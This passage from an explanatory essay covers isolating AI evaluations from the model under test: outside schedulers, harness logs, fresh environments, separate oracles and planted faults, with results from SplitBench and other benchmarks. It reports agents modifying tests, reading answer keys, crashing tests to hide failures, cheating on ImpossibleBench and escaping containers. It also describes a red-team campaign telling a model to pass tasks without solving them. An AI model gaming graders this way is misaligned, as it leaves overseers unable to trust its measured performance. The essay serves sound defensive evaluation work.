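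The self-prediction result mainly supports asking a model what it would do in a simple, familiar situation. A developer can check the answer by putting the model in that situation. The result does not support asking whether the assistant ran all twenty probes yesterday, which depends on a record of the past, or whether it has forgotten anything. If a summary has removed the new time of a dental appointment, the assistant may predict that it would give the right time because it still has the old one.

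Confession training wouldn't reveal such a loss either, because the assistant hasn't noticed it. Mahran argues that if a model is trying to conceal something, its self-report adds nothing to what testing can already show.

A developer could still test whether the assistant's predictions are useful. Before each day's probes, the assistant would say which questions it expected to get wrong, and an outside program would then ask all twenty. If the assistant did worse on the questions it had flagged, the developer could add probes on those subjects. The developer should also choose other questions at random, because the assistant may not expect the failures caused by a bad summary.

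## Moving the running and grading of tests outside the model's control

The calendar assistant from the opening example has to answer questions about what it remembers, but it also decides when to ask them and records the results. Its developer can take over those other two jobs one at a time, so that the assistant only answers questions.

### Rebuilding the memory test

The developer should first take over launching the probes, because a probe that never runs leaves no answer to regrade. The developer puts the questions on a second computer, where an ordinary scheduling program sends twenty a day. A bad summary can still remove a fact from the assistant's memory, but it can't stop the probes, because the assistant no longer has to remember an instruction to run them. In the earlier calculation, the assistant skipped 200 of 1,000 probes and its log showed a failure rate of 5%. If the scheduler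 sends all 1,000, the log shows 200 failures, which gives the true rate of 20%.

The harness then takes over the recording. It writes a row to a file for each probe before sending the question, so the developer knows how many answers were due. It later adds the answer, an error message or a note that no answer arrived. The assistant can't write to this file, so it can't fill in the day's entries in the evening or leave some out.

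A row without an answer still needs an explanation, because the network may have failed or the assistant may have got stuck searching a damaged memory. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) describes a harness for electrical engineering tasks that sorts such failures by cause. It repeats a run after an outside fault such as a dropped connection, but never because the agent gave a poor answer or no answer while everything else was working. Repeating those runs would give the agent extra chances. An agent that is right 70% of the time would score 91% with a second, independent try after each wrong answer. The harness also reports scores with and without the repeated runs.

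Some probes may require more than a text answer, such as a script that lists next week's appointments. The harness should copy the script into a fresh environment and run it there, so that it can't rely on files or tools the assistant left behind. In *BenchMeUp* (2026), agents built 198 software test cases, and the harness replayed their scripts in new containers (isolated environments for running programs). In 108 cases, a stage that had worked in the agent's own container failed in the new one, usually because it needed something the agent had installed or left in the original.

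Emptying the working folder between runs is not enough to keep them separate. *Scientific Agents* (2026) reports that its cloud service cleared only that folder when it reused a container, so installed packages and temporary files could pass from one run to the next. There was no sign that any agent had read another run's results, but nobody had logged which runs shared a container.

The assistant itself must keep its history, because the test measures that history. But asking about the dental appointment can remind the assistant of it and change later answers. The developer can avoid this by sending each question to a saved copy of the assistant and deleting the copy afterwards.

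Finally, the developer moves the answer key and the grading script to a computer the assistant can't read, so it can no longer come across the key while searching a folder. If the assistant had been grading its own answers, the move would also stop it from marking "Tuesday" correct because it had forgotten the hour.

| Change | Fault it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An outside program sends the probes | The assistant skips probes after losing the instruction | The assistant returns an error or no answer |
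| The harness records every probe | Rows go missing, or the assistant writes them later | The harness misjudges why an answer is missing |
| A fresh environment runs submitted work | Leftover files or altered tools help the work pass | The submitted code produces false output |
| A separate grader holds the answers | The assistant sees the key or marks itself too generously | The key is wrong or too lenient |

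A separate grader matters even when an agent always submits work. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reports on 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work every time, but only 44% of its runs passed an outside check. Under Jarmak's rule, an agent's report can mark a job as ready for checking but never as complete.

### Why an instruction is not enough

Trashchenkov argues that the isolation between an agent and its evaluator must be "structural rather than instructional". If the developer only tells the agent not to open the answer key, nothing forces it to obey, and an agent that can search the file system may find the evaluator and use it to grade itself. The power-systems harness removes the answers and grading code from each task before the agent sees it, then runs the agent in a sandbox from which it cannot reach them.

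Trashchenkov argues this from principle and doesn't measure how often agents obey. The ImpossibleBench results suggest that obedience varies, since a clearer instruction nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems but helped much less on harder ones.

The case for outside control is stronger when the assistant can forget its instructions. An instruction to leave the answer key alone is part of the text that the assistant's software summarises, so one bad summary can remove both a fact being tested and the rule that protects the test. A file permission works whether or not the assistant remembers it. Jarmak makes a similar point about an incident in which an agent could reach both a database and its recovery data. The possible damage depended on what the agent was able to do, which a warning in its prompt would not have changed.

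The developer can make part of the method public. Trashchenkov publishes a program that makes new test cases by changing the numbers in public ones, but keeps the random seed private. The seed is a starting value that determines every random choice the program makes, so anyone can inspect the program without learning the next round's questions. The developer of the calendar assistant could generate names, dates and places in the same way.

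### How SplitBench separates the work from the verdict

Houlamy and colleagues built SplitBench to keep submitted code from interfering with grading. The model does the task in one environment, the submitted code runs in another, and a trusted program outside both grades it.

In one task, the agent must extend a small programming language so that a user can select every second letter of a word. For "abcdef", the correct result is "ace". SplitBench handles this task in four steps.

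1. The agent edits the language's code in the *agent environment*. It can run its own tests there, but they don't count.
2. After the agent stops, SplitBench copies out the files it changed, and only from folders that are meant to hold its work. Changed test files, running programs and tools installed elsewhere stay behind.
3. SplitBench adds these files to a clean copy of the original project in the *evaluation environment*, which has no network access. A small program called an adapter enters "abcdef" and returns the result.
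4. The *oracle*, which holds the expected answers, compares that result with "ace" and decides whether the test passed.

Houlamy and colleagues assume that the agent's code may take over the whole evaluation environment, including the adapter. The code could then report that every test passed, but this would not help, because the oracle checks for the expected answer, "ace". That answer never enters the environment, so if the test is well designed, the code has to do the task to produce it.

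SplitBench runs each test, or group of related tests, in its own copy of the environment and then deletes that copy. A crash or timeout there counts as a failure, so an agent can't turn a bad result into a missing one by crashing the test. Only a fault in the outside infrastructure makes an attempt invalid.

### Converting 180 existing tasks

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE (a set of long programming tasks), and succeeded with 180. They excluded 14 of the others because they needed something SplitBench doesn't support, such as a running service or a speed target. The remaining eight had problems such as excessive size or an official solution that failed the task's own tests.

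Coding agents did the conversions. One copy of Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote each task's grading, and another checked the result until it found no more mistakes. The reviewer found something to correct in 173 of the 180 conversions, including at least one security problem in 67 of them.

The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempt the tasks, and ran the original grader and SplitBench on the same files. The two graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader counted crashed tests as passes. In twelve others, the agent had changed the tests or added tests that didn't work, which affected only the original grader. The last disagreement involved code that passed on some runs and failed on others.

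The comparison leaves out seven attempts that SplitBench rejected because of an error in two conversions. Counting all seven as disagreements would lower the agreement only to about 98.2%. High agreement shows that the conversions preserved the original verdicts, but not that those verdicts were right, because a test that accepts a wrong solution under both graders still counts as agreement.

To test resistance to cheating, the researchers told Claude Opus 5.5 to pass each task without solving it. It tried each task twice, once knowing only the general design and once with the adapter and the oracle's code but not the expected answers. The model's safety measures stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. The table covers the others.

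| Result | General design known | Grading code also known |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed because the original tests were weak | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using answers already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed by returning expected results without the required code | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of a conversion error | 1 | 1 |

The 75% is a worst-case figure, since the attacker had the grading code and instructions to cheat. None of the passes came from a flaw in SplitBench itself. But the attacker had only one try at each level and was not allowed to attack the container or the network controls, whose code Houlamy and colleagues reviewed separately. SplitBench also depends on the agent staying inside its container, and some agents in the Hugging Face incident escaped theirs.

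While converting the tasks, the agents wrote 429 attacks. The original graders accepted 230 of them, and SplitBench accepted none. The zero is weaker evidence for SplitBench than it looks, because the researchers admitted a conversion only after every attack had failed. The 230 accepted attacks are more informative because they show how easily code could fool the original graders.

SplitBench also makes an exception for regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken existing features. Some tasks have thousands of them, and in 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions SplitBench accepts the results that the original test software reports. The agent's code could falsify those results to hide damage to an existing feature, though it would still have to produce the right values for the new one.

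### Rebuilding the submission or stopping the agent

In *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to set up an application to run with its databases and monitoring. When the agent submits its work, the harness collects only certain files, such as configuration files, and shuts down everything the agent had running. It then rebuilds the system in a clean environment and runs hidden checks. A service that the agent started by hand earns no credit, and the task description warns the agent about this. The best of seven models solved 75% of the 136 tasks.

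Unlike SplitBench, this approach can test a running service, because its harness starts the service from the agent's files. But Ding and colleagues designed their isolation to prevent accidental or opportunistic access, not to stop an attacker as determined as the one SplitBench assumes.

The rebuilt system can also contain a self-report. Applications often have a health check that signals to other software whether they are ready, and here the agent writes it. Ding and colleagues tried a health check with no real test behind it. It passed the readiness stage but didn't solve any task, because later checks tested what the application did.

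*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) asks models to build agents for business tasks such as checking invoices. The benchmark shuts the builder down before starting a second environment with new data, where the finished agent does the scored work. The builder therefore can't read the new data or revise its agent to fit. However, the code it wrote still runs, so a shutdown alone doesn't protect a grader that the code can reach.

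The new data showed that the builders' own tests overstated how much the agents improved. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score rose by 16.9 points on those tests between the first and last versions of an agent, but by only 3.2 on the new data. When both scores changed after a revision, they moved in the same direction 10 times out of 11. The model's own tests were therefore a fair guide to whether a revision helped, but not to how much. This comes from only 24 revisions, and Srivastava and colleagues left out 8 of the 21 builds because the model's first score on its own tests left no room for improvement.

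Other benchmarks use parts of these designs. *AgentSWE* freezes the submission and checks that it is unchanged before running new cases. In *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), agents build climate models in a container that never holds the graders or any observations from after 2014. Grading takes place outside the container after the run ends.

### Estimating failures with planted errors

A separate grader can still be wrong. The developer can measure how often by using seeded faults together with answers known to be right.

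Suppose the developer mixes 50 wrong answers and 50 right ones into the assistant's real answers. The grader catches 40 of the wrong ones, a detection rate of 80%, and rejects one of the right ones, a false-alarm rate of 2%. Among 1,000 real answers, it reports 80 failures, or 8%. Those reports include 80% of the real failures and 2% of the correct answers. Rearranging gives

real failure rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

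which is (0.08 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 7.7%. Without any false alarms, the estimate would be 10%.

One false alarm in 50 is weak evidence, though, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. At 8%, every reported failure could be a false alarm. Since most of the real answers are right, the developer should plant many more than 50 right answers.

The estimate also assumes that the grader catches planted errors as often as real ones, which is untrue if the grader and the assistant share a failure. If the grader catches 80% of the planted errors but only 40% of the assistant's own errors, the real failure rate is about 16%, twice the estimate. The developer can reduce this risk by planting mistakes that people have found in the assistant's past answers, or by changing one detail in a genuine answer.

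*We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) used small changes of this kind to test a scorer for AI code reviews. The researchers changed a location, a number or the file version in true statements about code, then mixed the altered statements with an equal number of unchanged ones. In their first set, the item labels revealed which statements were false, so the scorer could have achieved a perfect score by reading the labels. They discarded that set and made another with meaningless labels in random order.

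A developer can plant faults at other steps too. If they delete one answer on its way to the harness, the log should list it as missing. Deleting facts from a saved copy of the assistant tests the whole process, from memory to score.

### A reference case that exposed a broken evaluator

Planted errors can also reveal that the evaluation software doesn't work at all. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compare tools that look for mistakes in records of agent runs. For one set of tests, they took customer-service records and replaced an identifier the agent had looked up, such as an order number, with one from another run. A tool then had to pick out the altered step.

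Before using these records, the researchers tried six simple programs that looked only for signs of editing and should have done no better than chance. They also ran a reference checker that looked for identifiers with no source in the record and should have found every altered step. In the first version, every program scored zero, and the software rejected the planted faults as unsuitable.

A problem with the faults could have explained the zeros from the six simple programs, but the reference checker could not have scored zero if the evaluator worked. Zhao and colleagues found that the evaluator had built its list of possible answers after the edit, which left the correct step off the list. Once they fixed this, the reference checker found every planted fault.

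Another set of planted faults had a different problem. Every unedited record in that set followed a pattern that the edits broke. A simple check for the pattern found the altered step in all 188 edited records and flagged none of the 188 originals. A tool could therefore get a perfect score without analyzing what had gone wrong in the run.

Zhao and colleagues now require planted faults to pass five tests. Each fault must match a known kind of failure, and simple checks must not be able to detect it from traces of the editing. Edited records must otherwise resemble unedited ones. The correct answer can't depend on any of the tools being tested, and people must confirm that the fault is real. Neither of their sets of planted faults has passed all five tests, so they don't use the results to rank tools. They also don't treat a clean result from a check for editing traces as evidence until they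 have shown that the check can find such traces.

It takes less work to check a grader by submitting a known solution, which should pass, and an empty one, which should fail. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) did this on all 109 of its tasks and got scores of exactly 1 and 0. But a grader that accepts any non-empty answer would give the same scores. *FDE-Bench* therefore adds two more submissions that must fail. One copies the requirements into configuration files without looking at the application, and the other is a minimal program that only responds when contacted. A crash in one of these runs doesn't count as the required failure.

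Results from real agents can also help reveal defects in a benchmark. When every agent failed the same task, Trashchenkov checked the task and its evaluator, and in one case found a bug that the benchmark's own consistency checks had missed. A person still has to check, because some questions that leading models all fail are sound.

### What can still go wrong

Separating the grader from the model doesn't improve the tests themselves. On at least 34 of SplitBench's 180 tasks, the original tests accepted work that didn't solve the task. One test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in a file, so a file with millions of numbers passed. Similarly, if the calendar assistant's answer key accepts any answer containing "Tuesday", it would accept a list of every day of the week. *BenchMeUp* has the same limit, since replaying a test in a fresh environment shows that the result is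 repeatable but not that the test is right.

The model being tested may also have written the test code that now runs outside its control. Suppose the developer asks the assistant's underlying model to write the scheduler, and the model confuses two time zones. All the probes then arrive at night, when the assistant is handling few other requests. Even though the assistant can't change the scheduler, the score leaves out the busy hours, when the assistant performs worst.

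SplitBench carries some of this risk, because coding agents converted the tasks and helped write the framework. The reviewing agent approved two faulty conversions, including one where a comment in the oracle's code revealed the answer. The attacking agent exposed both, but it was the same model as the converter and reviewer, so it may have missed errors that all three would make. Houlamy and colleagues say a benchmark without such an attack campaign should have a person review every conversion.

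The conversions are a lot to read. The one for the letter-selection task has about 560 lines of code, and if that is typical, all 180 would come to roughly 100,000 lines. Excluding later revisions, the agents' work on the 180 tasks cost about $3,000 at standard prices. The median was about $10 per task, but some tasks cost far more. Once the tasks were ready, attempts took about as long as before. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the median was 157 seconds under SplitBench and 152 seconds with the original setup.

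The calendar test takes much less work to separate from the model. It needs a scheduled program, a log and a short answer key, and a person could read all the code in an hour or so. The main drawback may be the loss of privacy, because the key and the saved copies put someone's appointments and mail in a second place. An outside organisation that ran the test would also need access to them.

An outside scheduler can also make a test easier to recognise. Twenty neatly worded questions sent at fixed times don't look like the owner's usual messages, and the assistant might search its notes more carefully when answering them. The developer can vary the timing and copy the owner's style. A person could also look up the right answers to some of the owner's real questions and check whether the assistant does equally well on those.

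The controlled setting may remove the conditions that cause the failure. The assistant loses facts on busy days, when a long history forces its software to summarise. If the developer tests a new copy in a sandbox with a short history, the software never has to summarise and the memory looks fine. The saved copies therefore have to come from ordinary working days, including the busiest.

Having an outside program start the test also changes what the test measures. When the assistant failed to run its probes, that was a failure its owner would care about, because it might also fail to send a reminder. Once an outside program sends every question, the score still measures recall but no longer measures whether the assistant acts without a prompt. The developer needs a separate test for that, such as a few harmless errands that the assistant must start by itself at set times, while an outside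 program records whether it does.
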